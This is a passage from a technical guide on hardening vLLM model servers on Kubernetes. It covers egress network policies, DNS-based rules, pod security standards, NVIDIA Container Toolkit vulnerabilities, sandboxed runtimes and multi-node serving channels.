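  namespace: llm
spec:
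  podSelector:
    matchLabels:
      app: vllm
  policyTypes:
  - Egress
  egress:
  - to:
    - ipBlock:
        cidr: 0.0.0.0/0
        except:
        - 169.254.0.0/16
        - 100.64.0.0/10
        - 192.168.0.0/16
        - 172.16.0.0/12
        - 10.0.0.0/8
    ports:
    - protocol: TCP
      port: 443
```

"0.0.0.0/0" means every IPv4 address. The last three exceptions are private ranges, and most clusters take their pod, Service and node addresses from them. Some providers use 100.64.0.0/10 for the same purpose. The first range contains the metadata service's address, 169.254.169.254. The port limit also helps protect that service, which normally answers on port 80, because the rule allows only port 443.

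The exceptions narrow only this entry, so another policy can still allow addresses in those ranges. This is why vLLM can reach the DNS pods, which have private addresses. It also means that a forgotten policy allowing all egress from "llm" would reopen access to the metadata service.

This rule may cover an API server with a public address, since managed clusters often offer it on port 443. Kubernetes also does not specify whether a plugin applies an ipBlock before or after it replaces a Service's address with the real destination. An administrator who wants to stop vLLM from reaching the API server should test this.

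On AWS, Sysdig also recommends configuring the machines to require a session token before the metadata service answers. An image loader cannot send the type of request needed to get the token. A second setting, a hop limit of 1, stops the reply carrying the token from travelling beyond the node to a pod with its own network address. Both settings still work if someone deletes the network policy.

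### Downloading the weights or mounting them

The rule that allows downloads applies for as long as the pod exists. If vLLM spends 10 minutes downloading its weights and then runs for 30 days, it keeps internet access for those 30 days while processing input from strangers, even though it no longer needs that access.

Moving the download into an init container, which runs before the main one and then exits, doesn't solve this. Kubernetes applies a network policy to every container in a pod, so vLLM would have the same access as the init container.

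A separate pod does solve it. A Job, which is a Kubernetes object that runs a pod until its task is done, can copy the weights to a volume under the label "app: weight-loader". The administrator then changes the podSelector in "allow-dns" and "allow-weight-download" from "app: vllm" to "app: weight-loader". The vLLM pod keeps only the default-deny policy and mounts the volume read-only:

```yaml
containers:
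- name: vllm
  command: ["vllm", "serve", "/models/chat"]
  env:
  - name: HF_HUB_OFFLINE
    value: "1"
  volumeMounts:
  - name: weights
    mountPath: /models
    readOnly: true
volumes:
- name: weights
  persistentVolumeClaim:
    claimName: model-weights
```

Setting the variable HF_HUB_OFFLINE stops the Hugging Face library, which vLLM uses to find models, from contacting the Hugging Face website. If the weights are on a volume and images are sent inside the requests, vLLM may not need DNS either. Running a test copy of the server without DNS will show whether any optional feature depends on it.

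| | Downloads at start | Weights on a volume |
|---|---|---|
| Internet access while serving | Port 443 on any public address | None |
| DNS lookups | Yes | None, if no feature needs them |
| Restart when the model's source is down | Fails unless the pod has a cached copy | Works |
| Extra work | None | A Job for each new model and shared storage |

The first attempt to download at startup may also fail, because the plugin may apply the policy that blocks a new pod's traffic before the ones that allow it, which can briefly leave the pod without network access. The Kubernetes project suggests using an init container that waits until the destination responds.

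The volume makes the loading Job more important to protect, since whoever controls the Job can replace the model. However, the Job receives no customer prompts and runs for only a few minutes. It should not be able to write to vLLM's cache directory, because vLLM loads cached files without verifying them and some of their formats can run code.

Assuming that the example cluster has two DNS pods, the three policies reduce the number of pods vLLM can connect to from 199 to 2. With weights on a volume and no DNS rule, the number is 0. The same policies would have had mixed results against the six image requests that Sysdig recorded:

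| Address in the request | Downloads at start | Weights on a volume |
|---|---|---|
| Metadata service, port 80 | Blocked | Blocked |
| Own machine, four ports | Not blocked | Not blocked |
| Callback service, port 80 | Connection blocked, but the DNS lookup gets out | Connection and lookup blocked |

A NetworkPolicy cannot block a pod's connections to itself. This matters less in Kubernetes than on the honeypot, because the local address inside a pod leads only to containers in that pod. In the example cluster, a Redis database would run in its own pod, and the policy would block connections to it. The exception is a pod on the host network, whose local address is the node's.

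### What can still get out

An egress policy doesn't affect the answers vLLM sends to the gateway, so an attacker who runs code inside vLLM can put stolen data into those answers.

DNS can also carry data. A program can encode part of a stolen password in a hostname under a domain the attacker owns, then look it up. The cluster's DNS pods forward the query to the attacker's DNS server, which records it. vLLM never connects to that server, and "allow-dns" permits the lookup. This method is slow, but fast enough for something as short as a password or an API key.

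Each permitted destination gives an attacker another place to send data. If vLLM can reach any public address on port 443, an attacker can upload data to their own server. Allowing only one storage provider is better, but an attacker may have an account with the same provider.

The exemption for the pod's own node also covers egress, whatever address ranges the policy lists. On AWS the metadata service runs outside the node's operating system, so a plugin can block it. Some clusters run a program on every node that answers at the metadata address, and the exemption may then override the exception in the policy. The same can happen with a DNS cache on each node, so removing "allow-dns" might not stop lookups. Only a test from inside the pod will show whether a particular plugin blocks the metadata address or DNS lookups in these clusters.

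As with ingress, existing connections may stay open after a new policy takes effect, so an administrator who suspects a break-in should also replace the pod.

### Rules based on domain names

Some plugins can restrict a pod to named sites, which the standard NetworkPolicy cannot do. Cilium's version works in steps:

1. The pod asks for the address of a name, and Cilium sends the question through its own DNS proxy.
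2. The proxy checks the name against the policy and refuses names that the policy doesn't allow.
3. If it allows the name, the proxy passes the question on and records the addresses in the answer.
4. Cilium lets the pod connect to those addresses, and takes account of how long the DNS answer remains valid.

If the company keeps its models at models.example.com, this policy for the loading Job can replace both "allow-dns" and "allow-weight-download":

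```yaml
apiVersion: cilium.io/v2
kind: CiliumNetworkPolicy
metadata:
  name: allow-model-store
  namespace: llm
spec:
  endpointSelector:
    matchLabels:
      app: weight-loader
  egress:
  - toEndpoints:
    - matchLabels:
        "k8s:io.kubernetes.pod.namespace": kube-system
        "k8s:k8s-app": kube-dns
    toPorts:
    - ports:
      - port: "53"
        protocol: ANY
      rules:
        dns:
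        - matchName: models.example.com
  - toFQDNs:
    - matchName: models.example.com
    toPorts:
    - ports:
      - port: "443"
        protocol: TCP
```

The DNS part is necessary because Cilium gets the addresses only from lookups that pass through its proxy. It also closes most of the DNS leak. Cilium's *Layer 7 Policies* explains that the proxy can allow or refuse particular names, so a lookup in an attacker's domain would fail. The two older policies must be removed, because a plain rule that permits all lookups or all public addresses would defeat the new restrictions.

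Cilium's *Layer 3 Policies* warns that rules based on names have all the limits of rules based on addresses. Many websites use content delivery networks, where one address can serve thousands of domains. If models.example.com is on such a network, the pod may also reach other sites at the same address, including one owned by the attacker.

Cilium's *Locking Down External Access with DNS-Based Policies* shows that a policy can also allow patterns such as "*.github.com". But a broad pattern permits more names, and so more ways to send data out.

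On Azure's managed Kubernetes service, this kind of filtering is part of a paid add-on, and Microsoft's documentation warns that performance may fall when a pod handles more than 1,000 requests per second. Containers based on Alpine Linux may also fail to resolve permitted domain names, because their DNS software handles the cluster's search suffixes differently. Neither problem should affect a Job that downloads a few large files, but an administrator should test the container image first.

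### SAP AI Core and the proxy inside the pod

Cilium's DNS proxy runs on the node, outside the pods it restricts. In a service mesh such as Istio, each pod commonly has its own proxy, which intercepts the pod's traffic and applies rules to it. In 2024, the cloud security company Wiz showed the weakness of relying on such a proxy to confine its own pod.

Wiz examined SAP AI Core, a service on which SAP's customers train and run models. They could run their own code in pods on SAP's cluster, and SAP relied on an Istio proxy in each pod to keep that code away from the internal network. Istio redirects the pod's traffic through the proxy but exempts the proxy's own traffic, which would otherwise loop back forever. It recognises the exempt traffic by the user ID of the process that sends it. SAP let customers choose the user ID of their containers, so a customer's program could run under the proxy's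 ID and escape the restrictions.

Several services on the internal network required no authentication, and Wiz's researchers used them to obtain credentials for customers' cloud accounts and administrator rights over the cluster. SAP fixed the reported vulnerabilities before Wiz published its findings in July 2024.

A NetworkPolicy that limited egress from these pods would have blocked that route to the internal services. The network plugin filters packets on the node after they leave the pod, regardless of the sending process's user ID. The proxy is still useful for tasks a NetworkPolicy cannot do, such as encrypting traffic, but it should not be the only barrier around code that an attacker may control.

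### Cluster-wide rules that can deny

ClusterNetworkPolicy, a newer type of object, has the deny rules that NetworkPolicy lacks. Only cluster administrators should be able to edit it. It replaces AdminNetworkPolicy and BaselineAdminNetworkPolicy, which their working group merged because they were so similar (Network Policy API, *API update for v1alpha2*, 2025).

A cluster that supports it evaluates a new connection from vLLM in this order:

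1. It compares the connection with the cluster-wide policies in the "Admin" tier, starting with the lowest priority number and reading each policy from top to bottom. The first matching rule decides. "Accept" allows the connection, "Deny" blocks it and "Pass" leaves the decision to the next tier.
2. If no rule in the Admin tier settles the matter, ordinary NetworkPolicies apply. Once one of them isolates vLLM for egress, they allow or block the connection as usual.
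3. If no NetworkPolicy isolates vLLM for egress, the cluster-wide policies in the "Baseline" tier apply. These serve as defaults, which the owner of a namespace can override with a NetworkPolicy.
4. If nothing matches, the cluster allows the connection.

This policy blocks the metadata service for every pod in "llm", even if someone adds a permissive NetworkPolicy there:

```yaml
apiVersion: policy.networking.k8s.io/v1alpha2
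kind: ClusterNetworkPolicy
metadata:
  name: deny-metadata
spec:
  tier: Admin
  priority: 10
  subject:
    namespaces:
      matchLabels:
        kubernetes.io/metadata.name: llm
  egress:
  - name: deny-metadata
    action: Deny
    to:
    - networks:
      - 169.254.169.254/32
```

An administrator could extend the policy to the whole cluster, but some pods legitimately get cloud credentials from that address and would stop working. Unlike a NetworkPolicy, this object blocks one address without affecting other traffic. Google Cloud's *Configure cluster network policies* uses address ranges only in rules that accept traffic, so a rule like this one that blocks traffic needs testing before anyone relies on it.

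An "Accept" rule in the Admin tier can also undo a restriction. One of Google Cloud's examples lets every pod in the cluster reach the DNS service, whatever policies developers have written. In the example cluster, this policy would restore the vLLM pod's access to DNS, which its owner had deliberately removed. Giving the policy a narrower subject avoids this.

ClusterNetworkPolicy can match domain names too, but only in Admin tier rules that accept traffic, according to the Network Policy API's *API Object Overview*. To restrict a pod to certain sites, an administrator accepts their domain names first and then denies everything else. In its 2025 announcement, the working group had promised domain names in the Baseline tier as well. That tier now excludes them because a namespace owner could not override a domain name rule there with a NetworkPolicy, which cannot match domain names.

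As of October 2026, the interface is still in alpha. Seetharaman (2026) introduced the first version on June 2 in *[ANNOUNCE] Network Policy API v0.2.0 released* and named Calico and Kube-OVN among the plugins that supported it. Vibert and Chaiehloudj (2026) announced Cilium's support on July 30 in *Cilium 1.20*. Google offers the interface on clusters that run version 1.36 or later with Google's own network plugin, and SecurityBrief UK described that support in August as a preview.

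The working group aims to release a beta around KubeCon North America in late 2026. Until then, the group may remove the object or change it in incompatible ways, according to Network Policy API's *Versioning*. The June release already renamed one action and replaced the field for ports, so manifests for AdminNetworkPolicy need rewriting. A production cluster can use ClusterNetworkPolicy as an extra barrier, but the NetworkPolicies in "llm" should be strict enough to work without it.

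### Testing from inside the pod

The obvious way to test egress is to start a temporary pod with the label "app: vllm". In this cluster that would be a mistake, because the "vllm" Service would start sending customers' questions to it. It is safer to run the test inside the existing vLLM pod:

```
kubectl exec -n llm deploy/vllm -- python3 -c \
  "import socket; socket.create_connection(('169.254.169.254', 80), 5)"
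```

The command prints nothing if the connection succeeds. If the policy blocks it, an error normally appears after 5 seconds. As with the ingress tests, the administrator should also run the command before applying the policy, since a cloud without a service at that address would produce a similar error. She can repeat the test with the address of a pod in "apps" and with a public website on port 443. The website should be reachable only if vLLM downloads its own weights.

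Between tests, a separate monitoring tool has to watch for attempted connections. Sysdig advises alerting on any connection from an inference process to an internal, local or metadata address, because there should be none in normal operation. The example pod should make no such connections once its weights are on a volume, except for DNS lookups if the administrator still allows them.

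## NVIDIA Container Toolkit: what pod security standards stop in a GPU pod and what they miss

The network policies around vLLM protect it only while the pod has its own network address and its processes stay inside their container. A few lines in a pod's specification can break both conditions, and the Pod Security Standards forbid most of those lines. A GPU pod also depends on the NVIDIA Container Toolkit, which connects containers to NVIDIA's GPUs. The toolkit runs as root on the node, and checks of the pod's specification can't cover it. Since 2024, Wiz has found flaws in the toolkit that let an attacker take over the node with a malicious container image.

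### What each level forbids

Kubernetes' *Pod Security Standards* defines three levels. Privileged permits everything. Baseline forbids settings known to allow a node takeover, but accepts a pod that sets only the required fields. Restricted also requires the pod to give up rights that most programs never use.

| Setting | What it gives the pod | Baseline | Restricted |
|---|---|---|---|
| hostNetwork, hostPID, hostIPC | The node's network address, processes or shared memory | Forbidden | Forbidden |
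| Privileged mode | Nearly full control of the node | Forbidden | Forbidden |
| hostPath volume | Files from the node's disk | Forbidden | Forbidden |
| Host port | A port on the node's own address | Forbidden | Forbidden |
| Capabilities | Separate parts of root's power | May add 13 common ones | Must drop all, may add back NET_BIND_SERVICE |
| Root user | User ID 0, the same as root on the node | Allowed | Forbidden |
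| Privilege escalation | Programs with more rights than whoever starts them | Allowed | Forbidden |
| No seccomp filter | Every system call the kernel offers | Allowed if the field is empty | Forbidden |
| Other volume types | Various kinds of storage | Allowed | Eight types allowed |

Containers on one node share its Linux kernel, so capabilities and seccomp matter. A seccomp filter blocks system calls that ordinary programs rarely need, so an attacker inside the container can attack less of the kernel. A hostPath volume is a more direct danger because it can expose files on the node's disk, which holds credentials belonging to the kubelet and other pods.

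In a namespace that enforces baseline, Kubernetes would reject the AMD manifest from vLLM's guide, because it puts the pod on the host network.

Since Kubernetes 1.34, the baseline standard has also forbidden health checks that specify a host. The kubelet sends these checks from the node, so anyone who can create a pod could otherwise make the kubelet contact an address they chose. LMDeploy's image loader had the same weakness.

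### Applying a level to a namespace

Each of the three modes has its own namespace label, and Kubernetes' *Pod Security Admission* allows a different level for each. For "llm", the command could be:

```
kubectl label --overwrite namespace llm \
  pod-security.kubernetes.io/enforce=restricted \
  pod-security.kubernetes.io/enforce-version=v1.36 \
  pod-security.kubernetes.io/warn=restricted \
  pod-security.kubernetes.io/audit=restricted
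```

The "enforce" mode rejects a pod that breaks the rules, while the other two modes only report the violation. If the administrator first runs the command with "--dry-run=server", Kubernetes lists the running pods that would fail and changes nothing.

According to Kubernetes' *KEP-2579*, each change to the standards belongs to the Kubernetes version that introduced it. Because the version label pins "enforce" to v1.36, a cluster upgrade can't suddenly cause Kubernetes to reject vLLM's next pod. The other two modes have no version label here, so they follow the latest rules and show what will fail once the administrator raises the pin. If nobody raises it, newer restrictions won't be enforced. For example, a namespace pinned to v1.33 would still accept health checks that name a host.

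Administrators can also exempt particular users, namespaces or runtime classes in the API server's configuration. Exempting a user covers the pods that user creates directly, but not the pods of a Deployment, which a controller creates under its own identity. Exempting that controller is too broad, because anyone who can create a Deployment could then bypass the check. Kubernetes counts exempt requests in the metric pod_security_exemptions_total, so an unexpected rise is worth an alert.

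Anyone who can edit the namespace's labels can also lower its level.

### A vLLM pod that passes "restricted"

A minimal pod passes baseline but fails restricted on four counts. The error message in Google Cloud's *Apply predefined Pod-level security policies using PodSecurity* lists all four, with the value that each field needs: privilege escalation, capabilities, the root user and seccomp. This specification for vLLM corrects them, with DIGEST standing for the checksum of the image:

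```yaml
spec:
  automountServiceAccountToken: false
  enableServiceLinks: false
  securityContext:
    runAsNonRoot: true
    runAsUser: 2000
    runAsGroup: 2000
    seccompProfile:
      type: RuntimeDefault
  containers:
  - name: vllm
    image: registry.example.com/vllm@sha256:DIGEST
    command: ["vllm", "serve", "/models/chat"]
    env:
    - name: HF_HUB_OFFLINE
      value: "1"
    - name: HOME
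      value: /home/vllm
    - name: USER
      value: vllm
    ports:
    - containerPort: 8000
    securityContext:
      allowPrivilegeEscalation: false
      capabilities:
        drop: ["ALL"]
    resources:
      limits:
        nvidia.com/gpu: 1
        memory: 64Gi
    volumeMounts:
    - name: weights
      mountPath: /models
      readOnly: true
    - name: shm
      mountPath: /dev/shm
    - name: home
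      mountPath: /home/vllm
  volumes:
  - name: weights
    persistentVolumeClaim:
      claimName: model-weights
  - name: shm
    emptyDir:
      medium: Memory
      sizeLimit: 8Gi
  - name: home
    emptyDir: {}
```

These fields satisfy the restricted level:

- **runAsNonRoot** tells the kubelet not to start the container as root. The admission check reads only this field and does not look inside the image. If the image starts as root and nothing overrides that, Kubernetes accepts the pod but the container never starts.
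- **runAsUser** avoids this by choosing an ordinary user, here number 2000. That user must be able to read the weights, so the Job that copies them should run under the same number.
- **seccompProfile** applies the container runtime's standard filter. If a pod leaves this field out, many clusters apply no filter at all.
- **allowPrivilegeEscalation** set to false stops programs in the container from gaining more rights than the program that started them.
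- **capabilities** drops every special right. vLLM does not need NET_BIND_SERVICE, which lets a program open ports below 1024, because it listens on port 8000.

The restricted level doesn't require the remaining settings, but vLLM may fail without some of them. The pod gets a temporary home directory because an ordinary user often can't write to the one in an image built for root. The USER variable prevents an error in some Python libraries that look up the current user's name, which fails if the image has no name for user 2000. The line "enableServiceLinks: false" stops Kubernetes from setting a variable named VLLM_PORT in the pod for a Service called "vllm", which vLLM would read as one of its own settings.

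Sysdig describes a new alpha option in Kubernetes 1.37 that mounts a volume so that no program stored on it can run. This would suit the volume holding the model weights, which vLLM only reads. Using it for the home directory would probably break vLLM, which stores code there that it compiles for the GPU.

### How the GPU and shared memory reach the pod

The specification contains no hostPath volume, although a GPU appears on the node as a set of device files. The line "nvidia.com/gpu: 1" replaces it:

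1. NVIDIA's device plugin, a program that runs on every GPU node, tells the kubelet how many GPUs the node has.
2. The scheduler finds a node with a free GPU for the vLLM pod.
3. The kubelet asks the device plugin for one GPU, and the plugin replies with the details of a particular one.
4. While the container runtime is creating the container, the toolkit adds that GPU's device files and the driver's libraries to it.

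The device plugin itself has to mount a directory from the node, so it belongs in a separate namespace at the privileged level.

Depending on its configuration, the toolkit may also take its list of GPUs from an environment variable. Any pod can set this variable, so a pod that meets the restricted standard might use GPUs that the scheduler never assigned to it. Administrators can configure the toolkit to accept only the device plugin's list.

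vLLM's processes exchange data through shared memory, especially when one model runs on several GPUs in the same machine. Container runtimes usually provide only 64 MB of it. Operators sometimes set "hostIPC: true" to get more, but this gives the pod the node's own shared memory, including data that other processes keep there. Both baseline and restricted forbid it.

The pod above instead uses an emptyDir, a temporary volume that is deleted with the pod. The setting "medium: Memory" keeps the volume in RAM, and the pod mounts it at /dev/shm, where vLLM's processes expect shared memory. Data stored there counts towards the container's memory limit, so shared memory may take up to 8 of the 64 GiB.

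### Weights in an image volume

Kubernetes 1.36 made image volumes stable. An image volume mounts the contents of a container image as files, and Kubernetes' *KEP-4639* (2024) gives language model weights as one of its intended uses. The node downloads the image and mounts it read-only, so the vLLM pod needs neither internet access nor a separate Job to copy the weights. In the pod above, the weights volume would become:

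```yaml
- name: weights
  image:
    reference: registry.example.com/models/chat@sha256:DIGEST
```

Under the published standard, restricted rejects this pod because its volume type is not among the eight permitted: configMap, csi, downwardAPI, emptyDir, ephemeral, persistentVolumeClaim, projected and secret. Baseline accepts the pod because it forbids only hostPath volumes. The omission of this pod's volume type from the restricted list looks like an oversight, since a read-only copy of model files is hardly more dangerous than a persistent volume.

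The Kubernetes project last edited the published standard in August 2025, before image volumes became stable, so a current cluster may apply different rules. An administrator can check by running "kubectl apply --dry-run=server" on a single pod that has an image volume. If the cluster rejects the pod, the persistent volume is the better choice. Lowering the namespace to baseline would save one Job but would permit root and every other setting that only restricted forbids.

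### Intel's privileged namespace

Intel publishes the labels of every namespace in its reference deployment of AI software for companies. There were 27 labelled namespaces on June 2, 2026. Twelve enforced the restricted standard, three enforced baseline and twelve were privileged, including "llm-inference".

Intel gives one reason for all 12. Their workloads need to turn off seccomp, use the capabilities NET_ADMIN or NET_RAW, share the node's processes or network, or run as root. It names CPU inference with vLLM as an example, alongside load balancers and storage drivers, but doesn't specify which of these needs vLLM has. The GPU pod above should have none of them:

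| Need on Intel's list | In the example pod |
|---|---|
| Seccomp turned off | The standard filter should be enough |
| NET_ADMIN or NET_RAW | vLLM uses ordinary network connections |
| The node's processes or network | The pod has its own |
| Root | User 2000 can read the weights and write to its home directory |

On CPUs, the most likely reason is seccomp. In a machine with several processors, vLLM tries to keep each process's data in the memory closest to its processor, and standard seccomp filters block some of the system calls involved. vLLM still runs, but more slowly. An operator could copy the standard filter, permit those few calls, install the result on the nodes and select it with the seccomp type "Localhost". The Restricted standard accepts that type, so CPU inference may not need a privileged namespace. Running a model across several machines is a harder case, because fast networking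 can require an extra capability.

Intel also set the "warn" and "audit" labels on "llm-inference" to privileged, so neither mode reports anything. For KServe, a system for managing model servers, Intel set "enforce" to baseline and the other two modes to restricted. The same approach in "llm-inference" would have shown which settings vLLM needed.

### The flaws in the toolkit

When a GPU container starts, the runtime calls the toolkit before it starts the program inside. The toolkit runs as root on the node but handles files from the container's image. Wiz explains that key container security controls are not yet in effect at that point.

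CVE-2024-0132 arose because the toolkit checked a file path in the image before using it, and a malicious image could change where the path led between those two steps. The toolkit would then mount the node's own files into the container, and the attacker could use them to take control of the node. Wiz found that the flaw was exploitable at several cloud providers, and in some cases an attacker could have taken over a Kubernetes cluster shared by several customers.

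Wiz reported the flaw on September 1, 2024, and NVIDIA released an incomplete fix on September 26. GCVE's *CVE-2025-23359* lists versions through 1.17.3 as affected by the remaining problem. Version 1.17.4 fixes both flaws.

In CVE-2025-23266, the toolkit started a helper program as root on the node without removing environment variables set in the container image. These variables can change how a program behaves, so whoever built the image could run code as root outside the container. According to Wiz's *NVIDIAScape*, Wiz researchers reported the flaw at the hacking contest Pwn2Own Berlin in May 2025, and NVIDIA published its bulletin on July 15.

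Red Hat's *CVE-2026-24260* describes a third flaw, from 2026. It is another time-of-check to time-of-use flaw, meaning that something the toolkit has checked can change before it is used. Red Hat lists no workaround that meets its criteria, so operators have to update.

| Flaw | Published | Severity out of 10 | Affected toolkit versions | Fixed in |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CVE-2024-0132 | September 2024 | 9.0 | Through 1.16.1 | 1.16.2 in part, 1.17.4 fully |
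| CVE-2025-23266 | July 2025 | 9.0 | Through 1.17.7 | 1.17.8 |
| CVE-2026-24260 | July 2026 | 8.5 | Through 1.19.0 | 1.19.1 |

Kubernetes clusters often get the toolkit through NVIDIA's GPU Operator, which installs and updates the GPU software on every node. GCVE's *CVE-2025-23266*, which reproduces NVIDIA's own record, gives 25.3.0 as the last Operator version affected by the 2025 flaw, but Wiz gives 25.3.1, so it's safer to check the toolkit's version directly. For the 2026 flaw, Lutra Security's *CVE-2026-24260* (2026) lists Operator versions through 26.3.1 as affected.

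Clusters with the toolkit set up to use the Container Device Interface (CDI), a standard format for describing the devices a container needs, were safe from CVE-2024-0132, because the runtime then bypasses the vulnerable code. The 2025 flaw, however, affected CDI in toolkit versions before 1.17.5.

### Why the admission check cannot see them

Suppose the example cluster has two GPU nodes, one with toolkit version 1.17.7 and the other with 1.17.8, and the same vLLM pod could run on either. The API server checks the same pod specification in both cases and accepts it, usually before the scheduler has chosen a node. The specification doesn't show which toolkit version will set up the GPU.

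The check also doesn't examine the image's contents, which both attacks depend on. It has access only to the image's name and perhaps a checksum. The hardened fields (user 2000, the dropped capabilities and the seccomp filter) don't help, because they restrict vLLM's own process, which starts after the toolkit has done its work as root.

A customer who can only send prompts could not have exploited either flaw, because someone has to run the malicious image. An engineer might download one by mistake, or an attacker might replace an image in the company's registry or use permission to create pods to run one. Wiz therefore advises operators not to prioritize node updates by internet exposure.

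An attacker who escaped from the vLLM pod would be root on its node and could read the credentials of every other pod there. The network plugin enforces network policies on that same node, so they would no longer restrict the attacker.

Such flaws also occur outside GPU software. Velasco's *Alarming runC Flaws Enable Hackers To Exploit Docker Containers For Root Access* describes three in runc, which starts containers in most clusters, with or without GPUs. At least two resemble CVE-2024-0132, because they could cause runc to mount the wrong file.

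Pod security standards help against some kernel flaws. Cybernews' *Onslaught of Linux kernel bugs forces cyber pros to rethink security boundaries* reports on CVE-2026-72018, which developers patched in July 2026. An attacker needs the NET_ADMIN capability to exploit it, and both the baseline and restricted standards forbid that capability. Cybernews also quotes a count of 5,976 kernel vulnerabilities published since the start of the year. This count overstates the danger to containers, because the kernel's developers assign a CVE number to almost any bug that might affect security, and most of these bugs offer no way out of a container.

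### User namespaces

Updating the toolkit is the only full remedy for a known flaw, so an administrator needs to know which version each node runs. If the GPU Operator installed it, this command shows the version in the name of the image:

```
kubectl get daemonsets -A -o wide | grep container-toolkit
```

The pod needs a further barrier against undiscovered flaws, such as a user namespace, which Kubernetes made stable in version 1.36. Without one, root in a container has the same user ID as root on the node. If the specification includes "hostUsers: false", the kernel maps every user ID in the pod to a high number that has no special rights on the node. This helps the vLLM pod even though it doesn't run as root, because other pods may share its user ID, 2000, and a process that escaped could otherwise read their files.

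A user namespace would probably have limited the damage from CVE-2024-0132. Even with the node's files mounted in the container, a process with no rights on the node could have read only the files that every user can read. A user namespace would not have stopped CVE-2025-23266, because the helper program ran as root on the node, outside the pod's user namespace.

Mapping the IDs adds little overhead. Early versions had to change the owner of every file on a volume, which could be slow for large volumes. The kernel now translates the IDs when it mounts the volume, without changing the files on disk. The file system must support this, however, and NFS, which is often used to share weights between nodes, does not. An administrator should also check that the toolkit still sets up the GPU correctly.

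### Rules about images

Both of Wiz's attacks started with a malicious image, so it helps to limit which images can run. Pod Security Admission has no such rule, but administrators can write one as a ValidatingAdmissionPolicy, an object whose conditions the API server evaluates by itself:

```yaml
apiVersion: admissionregistration.k8s.io/v1
kind: ValidatingAdmissionPolicy
metadata:
  name: approved-images
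spec:
  failurePolicy: Fail
  matchConstraints:
    resourceRules:
    - apiGroups: [""]
      apiVersions: ["v1"]
      operations: ["CREATE", "UPDATE"]
      resources: ["pods", "pods/ephemeralcontainers"]
  variables:
  - name: images
    expression: >-
      object.spec.containers.map(c, c.image) +
      object.spec.?initContainers.orValue([]).map(c, c.image) +
      object.spec.?ephemeralContainers.orValue([]).map(c, c.image) +
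      object.spec.?volumes.orValue([])
        .filter(v, has(v.image)).map(v, v.image.reference)
  validations:
  - expression: >-
      variables.images.all(i,
        i.startsWith("registry.example.com/") &&
        i.contains("@sha256:"))
    message: Use an image from registry.example.com with a digest.
```

The policy lists every image that a pod refers to and requires each one to come from the company's registry. It also requires a digest, the checksum that fixes the exact contents, so nobody can replace an approved image under the same name. It covers updates because Kubernetes lets people change an existing pod's image. The last part of the list covers image volumes, which older rules tend to miss. The Kubernetes project warns that existing image checks need updating for this reason.

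The policy has no effect until a second object binds it to some namespaces:

```yaml
apiVersion: admissionregistration.k8s.io/v1
kind: ValidatingAdmissionPolicyBinding
metadata:
  name: approved-images-llm
spec:
  policyName: approved-images
  validationActions: ["Deny"]
  matchResources:
    namespaceSelector:
      matchLabels:
        kubernetes.io/metadata.name: llm
```

This binding covers only the "llm" namespace. If pods in "apps" can also run on GPU nodes, an attacker could start the malicious image in "apps" instead, so the binding has to include every namespace whose pods can run on those nodes.

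The rule accepts any image in the registry, so a pod passes even if an engineer has copied a malicious image there, or if an attacker has gained permission to upload images and edit the Deployment. Checking who signed an image requires an additional program that can contact the registry.

### Sandboxed runtimes

Wiz advises against relying on containers alone to keep customers apart and recommends at least one stronger barrier, such as virtualization. In Kubernetes, the `runtimeClassName` field selects the container runtime for a pod. gVisor and Kata Containers are runtimes that provide stronger isolation, and both can support GPUs.

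gVisor puts a program of its own between the container and the node's kernel. This program handles most system calls itself, so a flaw in the kernel is harder to reach. It can't do the same for a GPU, because the work has to reach NVIDIA's driver on the node. gVisor therefore passes on a limited set of driver calls, and only for driver versions that it supports. Work on the GPU itself should run at nearly full speed, but loading a model involves many file operations and may take longer.

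gVisor did not block CVE-2024-0132. Wiz confirmed that the toolkit would mount the node's files into a gVisor container too, although the next step of the attack needed changes on some Linux distributions. The toolkit prepared those files from outside the sandbox, so gVisor had no chance to intervene.

Kata starts each pod in a small virtual machine with its own kernel. The administrator assigns a whole GPU to the virtual machine, which also runs the driver. If the toolkit runs there too, the same flaw should give an attacker control of the virtual machine but not of the node. To reach the node, the attacker would need a second flaw, in the virtualization software or the hardware.

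The virtual machines that provide this protection each need their own memory and take longer to start than ordinary containers. The GPU Operator prepares a node either for ordinary containers or for assigning GPUs to virtual machines, so the company would need separate nodes for Kata. A GPU assigned to a virtual machine also can't be shared with pods outside it.

In the example cluster, one company owns all 200 pods and chooses their images, so current toolkit versions, the image rule and GPU nodes reserved for model servers are probably enough for vLLM. A provider whose customers bring their own images can't use such a rule and should run their pods in virtual machines. The Pod Security Standards have no setting that requires a sandbox, because Kubernetes has no standard definition of one. The provider would have to add another ValidatingAdmissionPolicy that rejects any customer's pod whose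 runtimeClassName isn't the one for Kata.

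## Multi-node serving: where network policies and pod security have to give way

The vLLM pod in the example uses one GPU and can run under the restricted standard behind a strict network policy. Larger models may need more GPUs than one machine holds, so operators run one model across pods on different machines. These pods exchange data over unauthenticated channels. The fastest channels also bypass the network plugin and need rights that the baseline standard forbids.

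### Why one model needs several pods

The open-source project llm-d runs vLLM across many machines on Kubernetes. According to llm-d's *Multi-Node Wide Expert Parallelism*, the weights of a model such as DeepSeek-R1 can take more than 500 GB. A machine with eight 80 GB GPUs has 640 GB of GPU memory, which leaves less than 140 GB for the key-value cache. This cache stores attention results for text the model has already processed, so the model doesn't recompute them for every new token. Each active conversation needs its own space in the cache, so a small cache limits how many conversations the server can handle at once.

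llm-d's *Wide Expert Parallelism* spreads DeepSeek-R1 over 32 GPUs. An older edition of the guide, llm-d's *Well-lit Path*, lists four model server pods: two for "prefill", which processes the prompt, and two for "decode", which generates the answer. They handle a question in five steps:

1. A proxy receives the question, and a scheduler picks the prefill and decode pods.
2. The prefill pods process the prompt. Much of DeepSeek-R1 consists of "experts", smaller networks of which only 8 out of 256 work on a given token. The pods send each token's intermediate results to the GPUs that hold its experts, then collect the output.
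3. The prefill pods return the location of the finished key-value cache.
4. The decode pods copy the cache from the prefill pods' GPU memory.
5. The decode pods generate the answer and consult the experts again for every token.

Suppose the company in the example adds a larger model in a new namespace, "llm-large", with one leader pod and three workers. LeaderWorkerSet, a Kubernetes add-on, creates such groups. In its *Basic* example, only the leader answers outside requests, and the workers do part of the computation.

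### Channels without authentication

vLLM's *Security* page calls all communication between the machines of such a group insecure by default and tells operators to put them on an isolated network. The main channels are:

| Channel | Purpose | Default port | Where it listens by default |
|---|---|---|---|
| torch.distributed | Coordinates processes and carries parts of the computation | Varies | Its store listens on every network interface |
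| Cache transfer | Moves the key-value cache | 14579 | Local address only |
| Data-parallel master | Coordinates copies of the model that share the work | 29500 | Local address only |
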